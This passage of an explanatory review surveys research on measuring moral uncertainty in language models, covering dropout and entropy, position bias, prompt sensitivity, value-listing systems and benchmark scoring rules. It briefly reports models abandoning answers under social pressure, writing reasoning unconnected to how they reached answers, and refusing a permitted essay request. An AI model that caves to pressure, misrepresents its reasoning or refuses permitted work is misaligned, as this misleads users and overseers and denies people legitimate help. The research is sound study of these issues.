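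At 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Among the larger gains, dropout reduced Llama-3.1-70B's distance from people by 22%, about as much as making a model ten times larger typically does. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured the same kind of distance for 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size typically reduces it by about 21%.

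Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human preferences, but their entropy results don't fit this explanation well. They split the total entropy into the average of the individual scenarios' entropies and the mutual information, using the same method as for an ensemble but with scenarios in place of models.

Dropout raised the total entropy and the mutual information but barely changed the average entropy per scenario. That average measures how unsure a model is about individual dilemmas, so on average the models were about as confident in each answer as before.

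This mutual information measures how much a model's answer depends on the scenario, not uncertainty about the model's parameters. Researchers could also use dropout to estimate uncertainty about the parameters. They would give the model the same dilemma many times, set different attention weights to zero each time, and measure how much the probabilities varied.

### Position bias or weaker preferences

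A reduction in position bias could produce the same entropy results. The total entropy depends only on how often a model answers "1" on average. If each group is equally likely to come first, a model without position bias averages 0.5 and has a total entropy of 1 bit. A lower total means the model is biased towards one label, so a rise in total entropy could mean that dropout reduced this bias.

For example, suppose a model sees the same dilemma twice, with the two groups in opposite orders. Entropies are in bits.

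| | Probability of "1", original order | Probability of "1", reversed order | Total entropy | Average for each scenario | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position bias | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Without position bias | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the model favors "1" in both orders, so it favors a different group when their order is reversed. In the second row, it favors the same group each time. Because the model is more consistent but no less certain, the total entropy and the mutual information rise while the average entropy for each scenario stays the same, as Kwon and colleagues found.

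The researchers found that most of the gain remained when they relabelled the answers "Option A" and "Option B". However, relabelling would not remove a bias toward the first option, and they do not report reversing the order. Running each dilemma in both orders would test whether this bias explains the gain.

Another possibility is that dropout weakened all of a model's preferences. Suppose two human effects are 0.5 and 0.1 and a model's are 0.9 and 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.81. Multiplying both model effects by 0.75 reduces the distance to 0.53, although the model still gives the two considerations the same relative weight. A model that answered at random would have effects of about zero, so its distance would equal the overall size of the human effects. Kwon and colleagues don't report that baseline, so it is unclear how many of the models were closer to the human effects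 than random answers would be.

The four largest gains came from models that started at a distance of more than 1.5, which is some evidence that their preferences were too strong. But weakening preferences should raise the average entropy for each scenario and lower the mutual information, which instead rose. Position bias therefore explains the entropy results better. It may not explain the distances, because the researchers calculated those from longer replies to a different set of dilemmas.

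There is also some direct evidence of improvement. When three annotators answered 100 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's answers were closer to theirs with dropout than without it. But this model had the largest gain, so the result may not hold for others. The researchers also note that dropout moved models further from human judgments on some dimensions, such as age and species, and that models should ideally learn uncertainty from their training data.

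Even a perfect match in average preferences wouldn't show that a model can find contested cases. A model that assigns a 100% probability to saving the larger group in 75% of dilemmas, and 0% in the rest, has the same average preference as one that assigns 75% in every dilemma.

### How much confidence depends on the prompt

Some changes to a prompt should change a model's confidence. Sauter and Schirmer added morally relevant context to the MoralChoice scenarios, for example by replacing strangers with members of the reader's family. This typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. Replacing strangers with relatives also shifted people's choices by about 12 points. If a model's probability of breaking a rule rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.88 bits, which may be a reasonable response to a harder case.

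In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, researchers rewrote 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and varied the instructions without changing the underlying cases, then counted how often four models changed their verdicts.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% |
| Small edits to irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| Short persuasive remarks | 10.8% |
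| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Removing the instructions | 55.0% |

Small edits had no more effect than rerunning the same prompt, but changing the narrator or the instructions had a much larger effect. Without instructions, the models gave open-ended advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of this advice agreed on only 66% of it, so some of the 55% probably reflects sorting errors.

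GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of the dilemmas. But moving the same instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Measuring its uncertainty by repeating one prompt would have missed almost all of this instability.

Repeated answers still carried some information, as the modest correlations reported earlier suggest. The estimated chance that a verdict would change was roughly twice as high when the normalized entropy of the verdicts was 0.4 (35–55%) as when it was 0.05 (15–25%). However, a verdict that is easy to change isn't necessarily one that people disagree about.

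Irrelevant text can make a clear case look contested. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before the MoralChoice scenarios. In low-ambiguity scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would follow the moral rule by an average of more than 30 percentage points. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would raise the entropy from 0.29 to 0.93 bits.

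Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability, so much of the effect may come from adding any text at all. The other two small models were less sensitive, and many of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant. Shaw and colleagues averaged over both answer orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain their results.

A model may abandon an answer under pressure even if it gave that answer a high probability. Kim and Flanigan (*Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, 2026) asked nine models factual questions and questions from ETHICS, then asked again with a claim that experts or most people favored a particular answer. The table shows how often models abandoned an answer that matched the label when the claim favored a different one.

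| Initial answers | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that matched the label | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Those with a probability above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

The models' confident factual answers were harder to change than their less confident ones, but this was not true of their moral answers. The moral result may be unreliable because the models matched only 50.3% of the moral labels before any pressure, when guessing would match 50%. Even GPT-4o matched only 48.6%, far below GPT-4's results on ETHICS in 2023. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the dataset into two-choice questions. If so, the experiment measured how models respond to confusing questions rather than how firmly they hold their moral judgments.

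Some changes in wording also change the question's meaning. Rodionov and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched 60% of the labels on long stories when they asked whether an average American would call the writer an "asshole", and 78% when they asked whether the writer did the right thing. Ross's distinction between wrong acts and blameworthy people suggests that these questions can have different answers. A confidence measure that averages the model's answers to both would count this difference as doubt.

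### Answer probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Reading off answer probabilities takes only one pass through the model, and it can detect a lean too slight to show up in ten replies. But some providers don't make these probabilities available. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 when Scherrer and colleagues ran their survey, which is one reason they counted replies. The probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. If a model writes out its reasoning first, it might give "wrong" a probability near 1 after one chain of reasoning and near 0 after another that favors "acceptable".

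Repeated sampling works with any model and captures this variation, but it needs many replies. If a model's probability of answering "wrong" is 0.9, ten replies will all be "wrong" about 35% of the time. The measured entropy is then zero, although the true value is 0.47 bits.

Temperature also affects how consistent a model's answers are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used a temperature of 0.4, which would turn a probability of 0.8 for a one-token answer into 0.97. This probably accounts for some of GPT-4.1's consistency. Both Scherrer and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also averaged over several question forms and both orders, so position bias is much less likely to be mistaken for a moral preference. This requires 60 replies per scenario.

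None of these experiments asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* came closest, by counting words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in the models' explanations. Retelling a dilemma in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewriting, but it made the explanations slightly more assertive, by the equivalent of about one extra confident word in every 1,200. A confident tone therefore did not indicate that a verdict would stay the same when the dilemma was retold.

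Researchers can also let a model decline to choose, but offering that option is not enough to make a model report doubt. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, models asked to allocate a kidney almost never chose indecision, even when it was offered as an answer, while people chose it much more often.

Most of this evidence on recent commercial models comes from repeated sampling, and it suggests that the models usually give firm answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed their verdicts when asked again, and Sauter and Schirmer found strong preferences in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. None of the experiments repeated the 2020 comparison by measuring how well a recent model's uncertainty separates contested cases from clear ones.

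Contested dilemmas may also be detectable from how much a reasoning model rechecks its answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, so they were not much steadier than ordinary models. The paper also looked for places in the reasoning where a model rechecked its conclusion or reconsidered its first reaction. When one model did this on a dilemma, the others did so 85% of the time. Different models agreed on the verdict only 25% of the time for the dilemmas with the most rechecking, compared with 82% for those with the least. Rechecking is therefore a promising way to find dilemmas that divide models, but it would still need testing against people's votes.

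## Naming the values in conflict

A confidence score can flag the nurse's case as doubtful, but it doesn't show what the doubt is about. To explain the doubt, a system has to name the values at stake and work out which action each one supports. One way to do this takes four steps.

1. List the values that might bear on the case.
2. Score how relevant each value is, and drop those below a threshold.
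3. Decide whether each remaining value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on the details.
4. Report a conflict if relevant values support different actions.

Here is how the steps might go for staying silent at the family's request, with relevance scores made up for illustration.

| Value | Relevance | Effect on staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | Opposes |
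| The patient's autonomy | 0.9 | Opposes |
| Sparing the patient distress | 0.8 | Supports |
| Respect for the family's wishes | 0.7 | Supports |
| Saving staff time | 0.1 | Supports |

A threshold of 0.5 excludes staff time. Values remain on both sides, so the system reports that honesty and autonomy conflict with sparing distress and respecting the family. The third step could also help detect missing details. If the description omits how much the patient wants to know, the system should arguably mark autonomy as "either", because some patients choose not to be told.

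A system can turn the list into a verdict by adding up the relevance on each side. Here the totals are 1.8 against silence and 1.5 for it, so 55% of the weight is against silence and the entropy is 0.99 bits. These figures depend heavily on the list.

| List of values | Weight opposing silence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The four relevant values above | 55% | 0.99 |
| Honesty split into honesty, truthfulness and transparency | 71% | 0.87 |
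| Sparing distress split into comfort, hope and peace of mind | 37% | 0.95 |
| Honesty and autonomy only | 100% | 0 |

The case is the same in every row. Listing one consideration under three names triples its influence, much as splitting deontology into two versions changed the trolley agent's decision. A coarse list can also hide the conflict. If the only value listed is "the patient's good", staying silent both serves and harms that value, and the list contains no second value to conflict with it.

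### Value Kaleidoscope

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) present a dataset called ValuePrism and a model called Kaleido that carries out these steps. To build the dataset, they filtered 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the Delphi demo down to 31,000. GPT-4 then listed values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights and duties for each situation, about seven in total. It explained each one and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context. This produced 218,000 items.

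Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset. All three workers who saw an item approved it 91% of the time and accepted its support-or-oppose label 87% of the time. The workers were also asked to add anything GPT-4 had missed, and did so only 0.35% of the time. The low rate is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because thinking of a missing value takes more effort than approving a list, and a worker who skipped the question would look the same as one who found no gaps.

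To see whose values the dataset represented, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds to judge items from 100 situations. They found no statistically significant differences between groups, but all the participants lived in the United States. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people in other countries, where customs about disclosure may differ, would judge the list for the nurse's case.

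Kaleido is a much smaller model than GPT-4 and was trained on GPT-4's lists. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for a situation, scores their relevance, and removes low-scoring candidates and near-duplicates. Some duplicates remain. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", the output includes rule-following, law-abiding behavior and a duty to follow traffic laws as three separate objections, although driving at the speed limit is legal.

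People preferred the lists from the model's three-billion-parameter version to GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. List length accounts for some of this preference. The standard setting, which produced about eight items, won 65% of comparisons on coverage. A setting that produced about 11 items won 86%, and one that produced five won 27%.

Kaleido's relevance scores matched human judgment only loosely. Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people whether each of 700 items was relevant, and compared the share who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.31 for the five model sizes. It helps explain this that Kaleido was trained to predict which values GPT-4 would list for a situation. Its positive examples were values that GPT-4 had listed for the situation, and its negative examples came from other situations.

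To get a verdict, the researchers multiplied each item's valence (its support for or opposition to the action) by its relevance and added up the results:

V(a) = sum over the listed items v of R(v | a) × V(v | a)

They expected the entropy of this output to be higher when people would disagree. They tested this on MoralChoice, which has low- and high-ambiguity scenarios, and on Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment. Entropy was higher for the ambiguous and controversial cases in both datasets, although nobody had trained Kaleido to detect them.

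This is encouraging, but neither dataset recorded how people divided on these cases. In Social Chemistry, the "controversial" group contained judgments that workers thought fewer than half of people would share. A judgment that only 5% of people share would qualify, even if the other 95% all rejected it. The test also left out judgments with estimated agreement between 50% and 99%, which probably include many of the harder cases.

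The formula also has no separate term for how much a value matters. In the case of lying to the murderer, saving a life and honesty are both clearly relevant, so they might score 1.0 and 0.9. Their weights are then 53% and 47%, and the entropy is above 0.99 bits, although hardly anyone doubts that lying is right. Entropy calculated this way is better at detecting value conflicts than at measuring uncertainty about the verdict.

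A system built to find considerations on both sides might invent them where none exist. Sorensen and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten plainly bad actions and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced nothing in favor of the bad ones or against the good ones. They call this limited evidence that it doesn't invent considerations. A system that invented one in 10% of such cases would still pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time.

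### Everyday dilemmas and the choice of list

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used lists of values to study what models prioritize. GPT-4 turned everyday actions into dilemmas with two options, described a bad outcome for each option, and then listed the people affected and the values involved. In one dilemma, a guest must decide whether to eat a dish they dislike that a friend worked hard to prepare. The researchers generated over 50,000 dilemmas and kept the 301 values that appeared in at least 100 of them. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360.

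They checked the dilemmas against 30 posts from the Reddit forum used in Scruples. For each post, they took the three closest dilemmas in the dataset and judged about half of these to be similar to the post. For five closely matched posts, about 60% of the values GPT-4 listed also appeared in readers' comments. GPT-4's lists therefore overlap with what people mention, but five posts are too few to show how much the lists leave out.

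Each time a model chose an option, Chiu and colleagues counted the values associated with that option as selected and those associated with the other as neglected. By this measure, GPT-4-turbo favored truthfulness by 9.4% and Mixtral-8x7B neglected it by 9.7%. GPT-4-turbo also favored transparency over privacy, although OpenAI's published principles included protecting people's privacy. Using system prompts to instruct GPT-4-turbo to prioritize particular values did little to change its choices.

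This method credits a choice to every value on the chosen side. In one dilemma described in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The values listed for disclosure are honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and those against it are self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure therefore counts as preferring all six to all three, even if honesty alone would have been enough to decide the choice.

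Other researchers use much shorter lists. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) prompts a model to name the one dominant value behind each option in one to four words. For the nurse, the model might name "honesty" and "compassion", which are easy to read but leave out autonomy and the family. Anthropic has compressed thousands of values into a few axes, such as emotional warmth versus rigor, because such a long list is hard to reason about. The axes work for comparing models, but telling the patient the truth gently could score well at both ends of the warmth and rigor axis.

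The right level of detail depends on the purpose. A short list of values is easier to check with people, while a long one is more likely to include the consideration that matters in an unusual case. Because a score can change with the list, researchers could calculate it with several lists and report how much it varies.

### Characters who are torn

Naming two conflicting values doesn't show whether someone who holds both would be undecided. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict this. It collects 345 long, human-written dilemmas, mostly from journalism, business and medicine. For each dilemma, GPT-4o drafted 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, and people revised them. The models had to judge whether Character A would find a given action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

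In some descriptions, Character A endorses both values equally, so the intended answer is "ambiguous". In others, Character A cares about both but gives one priority, so the intended answer is a clear yes or no. Here the models also had to recognize that acting on that priority would be uncomfortable.

| Model | Accuracy when the character is torn | Accuracy when one value has priority | Recognizes the discomfort |
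|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% | 95% |
| Mistral-123B | 63% | 85% | 86% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% |

GPT-5 scored low on torn characters because it usually gave a definite answer where Lee and colleagues wanted "ambiguous". It didn't generally fail to notice value conflicts, since it almost always recognized that a character could reach a clear decision and still feel uneasy about it, much as Ross describes feeling compunction after breaking a promise. DeepSeek 3.1 gave definite answers even more often and scored well below chance.

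One objection is that a definite answer may sometimes be right. If neither option is better, either may be permissible, so a torn character could reasonably call the action acceptable. But people seem to have understood the question as the researchers intended. Three students who didn't know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), and two other people matched the intended answers 92.8% of the time on a sample.

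Lee and colleagues also tested whether models could follow a change in a character's values. In half of these tests, a character who once favored one value comes to endorse both equally. The 14 models were on average 43 percentage points less accurate about the character's current view than about the earlier one. The researchers conclude that models struggle with value shifts, but the correct answer about the current view was always "ambiguous". The models gave that answer about 49% of the time for these characters, compared with 43% for characters who were torn from the start, so the change of values may not be the reason these questions were hard.

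In the other half, characters faced a challenge to their values but didn't change their minds. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 4 points on these cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 5. But a model could do well on them by ignoring the challenge, so these results don't establish that models can follow a real change. Characters who reverse their view completely would be a cleaner test, because the answer changes from yes to no. CLASH includes such characters, but the main comparison leaves them out.

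### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Researchers can create value conflicts instead of looking for them in existing dilemmas. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) builds 36 scenarios around 12 pairs of broad values. In a scenario that sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse.

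In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They took their values from the 3,307 that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had extracted from real conversations with Claude for *Values in the Wild*. They used three language models to write requests that set random pairs of these values against each other, and also produced versions in which the user already leans towards one value. This gave over 410,000 requests, of which they analyzed a varied subset of about 300,000.

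Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus first described seven possible ways of answering, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then matched every answer to one of them. The disagreement score for a request x is

D(x) = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

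Suppose a nurse asks for help giving vague answers to a patient's questions. If six models score 5 for honesty and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2, which is above the researchers' threshold of 1.5.

Over 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. No two models differed significantly on the other requests, just under 80,000, although every request was designed to contain a value conflict. So models often agree despite a value conflict, as people can.

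Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement indicated problems in OpenAI's specification. Three models judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. The table gives the share of requests on which all five answers failed, counting "ambiguous" rulings as failures.

| Requests | All five answers failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
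| High disagreement among all 12 models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest disagreement among the OpenAI models | 0.7% |
| Highest disagreement among the OpenAI models | 9.7% |

The reasoning is that when five models respond very differently, at least one response should comply with a clear specification. If none does, the specification may rule out every option. In one example, giving the user information would break the specification's safety rules, while refusing would break its instruction to assume good intentions.

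Even where disagreement was highest, though, at least one answer passed on about 90% of requests. The judges were also unreliable, with pairs of them agreeing on only 68% to 77% of answers (a kappa of 0.42), and one judge, o3, was also among the models being judged. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreements to unclear principles. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school science plan that leaves out evolution is still factually accurate. If unclear principles make the judges inconsistent too, their count of failures is harder to trust.

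A disagreement score can also miss a problem when models agree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because the specification tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, though it also tells them to be accurate.

The method helps identify which parts of a specification to reread. It is a less direct measure of moral uncertainty, because models can disagree when one developer trained for more caution than another, and they can agree because their training data is similar. If all 12 models' responses favored honesty in the nurse's case, the specification might be clear on the point while families and doctors remained divided.

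### A procedure for handling conflicts

In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) aim for a system that handles a conflict as well as finding it. Their main example is close to the nurse's. A medical adviser can give a blunt prognosis or present the same facts more gently. Both replies can be true, but they rate differently on "truth" and "grace", by which they mean respect for the person and care to avoid harm. Hughes and Nguyen propose five stages for the system.

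1. **Detect** a conflict by scoring possible replies on each value. Suppose a blunt reply scores 0.9 for truth and 0.3 for grace, and a gentle one 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing the blunt reply gains 0.3 in truth and loses 0.5 in grace. If the system tolerates changes of up to 0.2, it flags a conflict.
2. **Classify** the conflict by asking whether better measurement would remove it.
3. **Adjudicate** by applying fixed limits and looking for a better wording. If that fails, the system chooses the permitted reply with the highest expected choiceworthiness.
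4. **Disclose** the trade-off and the rule that settled it.
5. **Audit** the process from structured records.

The second stage suits the nurse's case, where asking what the patient wants to know might remove most of the conflict. The system treats any conflict that remains as a moral question. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) similarly separates conflicts between a model's knowledge and outside information from conflicts between values or ethical theories. It suggests that some conflicts between values or theories may have no solution.

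The third stage faces the familiar problem that different moral theories may not score options in the same units. Hughes and Nguyen suggest rescaling each theory's scores so that its worst permitted option gets 0 and its best gets 1. They also say that changing the credences from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice between a blunt and a gentle reply, but it can't under that rescaling. With two options, each theory gives 1 to the reply it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the blunt reply wins by 0.9 to 0.1 and then by 0.7 to 0.3. The choice changes only when the credences cross 0.5. Their claim could hold with other scales or with more options, but the example shows how much the choice can depend on the scale.

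If small changes to the credences or weights alter the choice, the system treats the options as incommensurable and offers a limited set of choices or refers the case to someone else. This caution is sensible, but the test doesn't show that the options are incommensurable, because two nearly tied options would also switch places after a small change.

∆Bench-mini, by Hughes and Nguyen, is a toy benchmark with five kinds of case. It tests whether a system follows their proposed procedure, for example by disclosing that a trade-off occurred, and its expected answers come from their framework. They leave comparison with people's moral judgments to future work and report no scores for any model.

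### Finding what matters without a hint

Most of these tests describe the conflict clearly, but a real nurse would have to pick it out from everything else that happens on the ward. The crucial detail, that the patient asked twice why their tablets had changed, might appear in a long account that also covers visiting hours and a broken lift.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the values in conflict. Six models and a group of ordinary people read short moral stories, identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. About 590 other people then compared pairs of responses without a fixed answer key.

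The first experiment used 12 published stories, including some from DailyDilemmas. Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a score equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human response.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones. No model did significantly better than people at finding the relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating a human response fell from 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's was 45% and DeepSeek V3's was 47%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people.

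Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy stories exaggerate models' moral skill because the writer has already selected what matters. The drop fits that explanation, but the new stories not only contained distractions but also could not have been in the models' training data. Adding distractions to the published stories would help separate these effects.

The human responses also had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill at this task or that the assessors couldn't recognize that skill. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant details.

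Models did relatively well at noticing missing information. Four beat people at this on the published stories, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did on the new ones. For the nurse, a model that asks what the patient wants to know may be more useful than one that ranks honesty and compassion without asking.

### Whether the listed values affect the verdict

A model could list sensible values for the nurse's case but base its verdict on something else, such as the usual association of "lied" with "wrong" in its training data. The list would then be a poor guide to how the model would judge the case if the facts changed.

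Kaleido avoids part of this problem because its verdict is a sum over the list. In the made-up example at the start of this section, setting honesty's weight to zero reduces the weight opposing silence from 55% to 38%, which changes the verdict. However, a neural network still produces the relevance and valence scores, and the sum doesn't show why it gave those scores.

Kaleido was also less accurate than Delphi. It matched 78% of the labels on examples from ETHICS, compared with Delphi's 86%. On Social Chemistry it matched 48%, hardly better than always giving the most common answer (47%), while Delphi matched 78%. Delphi had trained on such labels and Kaleido had not, so the gap isn't due only to Kaleido's more transparent method.

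A chat model names the values in conflict by generating more text. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that models can write fluent moral justifications that have no causal connection to their answers. It cites earlier evidence that even models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews related findings, including gaps between the principles models endorse and the judgments they make, and justifications that change with the user's apparent identity.

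CLASH includes an example in which Qwen3-32B correctly listed the values in conflict but gave an answer that didn't reflect the conflict. In the scenario, a bank employee could debit a customer's account without consent to save a colleague's job. The model described both values and wrote that the character might see the debit as "a necessary evil", but then answered "No". The intended answer was "ambiguous".

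The values a model mentions can also depend on the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about witnessing a crime, varying the severity of the crime and how close the witness was to the offender. The prompts asked whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model would. The researchers then used a dictionary to count words in the models' explanations that were linked to fairness, loyalty and other values.

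In one case, the witness's best friend has broken into a house. When asked whether reporting the break-in was right, o3-mini answered yes, and 60% of the value words in its explanation concerned fairness and none concerned loyalty. When asked whether people report it, the model answered no, and 67% of the value words concerned loyalty. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the reasons for doing something can differ from the reasons people fail to do it. The word count is also crude, since the dictionary found no loyalty words in the first explanation even though it rejected loyalty by stating that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act.

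If a model's stated values guide its behavior, they should help predict what it does in new cases. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used Zhang and colleagues' data to rank each model's values and found that the rankings only sometimes predicted behavior on other questions.

As safeguards, Hughes and Nguyen propose that the system choose its rule and its reply before writing the explanation, and that it run again on slightly altered versions of the case to check that it still chooses the same rule. Altering the facts is the stronger test, because a model could choose a rule first and record it without the rule having any effect on its reply. If the verdict in the nurse's case was based on autonomy, it should be more favorable to silence when the patient has asked not to be told, and it shouldn't depend on the patient's name.

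When models in the whistleblowing experiment predicted what people would do, reporting rates fell sharply as the offender became a closer friend or relative. But closeness made little difference to the models' judgments of what was right or to their own decisions. A model could therefore name loyalty as a value at stake in its own decision even though changing the relationship would hardly affect its answer.

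## How prizes and benchmarks shape the research

Researchers tend to build whatever scores well on the tests their field uses. A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, so its designers influence which problems other people work on. Prizes do the same by paying for progress on a chosen problem. The choice of scoring rule matters more than usual for moral uncertainty, because there is no agreed source of correct answers.

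### The moral uncertainty competition

In 2022, the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter announced a $100,000 competition for better uncertainty estimates on moral questions. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it. The first round was open until May 31, 2023. The organizers argued that systems that can reliably identify moral ambiguity are more likely to proceed cautiously or signal that an operator should step in. They planned to measure what they called "calibrated ethical awareness".

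The same issue advertised a forecasting competition with $625,000 in prizes. One sample question was whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile before January 1, 2023, and anyone can check those forecasts once the date has passed. The organizers of a moral uncertainty competition have to score entries against something other than outcomes, because no later event will show whether the nurse was wrong to stay silent.

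The announcement did not describe the task, the data or the metric, and no results seem to be public. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may explain this, because its charitable arm, the Future Fund, paid for a lot of AI safety work. Oliver Z, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in an online comment that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded".

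However, he was answering a question about another contest, the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, which had offered up to $500,000, with Future Fund support, for proposals for new benchmarks. Nobody in that exchange mentioned the moral uncertainty competition, so it is unclear whether that competition depended on the same money or the organizers cancelled it too.

"Calibrated ethical awareness" could refer to several different numbers. For the nurse's case, the organizers could have asked entrants for the probability that

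- most people would call the silence wrong,
- a randomly chosen person would call it wrong, or
- people are divided, with 40% to 60% on each side.

Suppose 55% of people call the silence wrong, and a model has that exact figure. Its best answers to the three questions are then 1, 0.55 and 1, none of which is a credence that the silence is wrong. If the competition scored predictions of the majority's verdict, an ideal entry would predict that verdict with complete certainty, even though the case divides people almost evenly.

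### What a score rewards

Suppose the organizers had supplied 200 cases, half of them contested, and asked for the probability that people are divided on each. Three detectors sort the cases into the same two groups of 100, one with 80 contested cases and the other with 20. The detectors differ only in the probability they give to the cases in each group.

| Probabilities for the two groups | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) |
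|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 80% | 0.29 | 0.24 |

AUROC depends only on how a detector orders the cases, so the three detectors would tie in a competition scored on AUROC alone, and entrants would have no reason to work on calibration. But if a hospital referred every case to which its detector assigned a probability above 0.7, it would refer the same 100 cases with either of the first two detectors and none with the third.

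The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the case is contested and 0 if it is clear. If the true chance is p and the detector states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The detector's answer affects only the (q − p)² term, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and cross-entropy is another example. To reward calibrated awareness, a competition would need to use a proper scoring rule, alone or alongside AUROC.

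A proper scoring rule would still not stop a detector from relying on irrelevant cues. Suppose 60% of the contested posts in a dataset are longer than 200 words, compared with 20% of the clear ones. A detector that checks only length would have an AUROC of 70%, about the same as the 69% that RoBERTa-large achieved on contentious posts in ETHICS. If half the posts are contested, the detector could give long posts a 0.75 probability of being contested and short ones 0.33, and be perfectly calibrated. It would be useless on a ward where nurses write brief notes about difficult cases.

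The source of a case can also reveal the answer. GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice, so a detector that recognized GPT-4's style could pick them out without using their moral content. The contentious and clear posts in the ETHICS test all came from one forum, which removes the most obvious version of this problem.

Organizers can guard against shortcuts without much effort. They can publish the score of a detector that uses only length, match contested and clear cases for length and topic, and hold out test cases from a source that entrants have not seen. If a detector trained on forum posts also worked on records of hospital ethics consultations, it would be much more convincing than one tested only on more forum posts.

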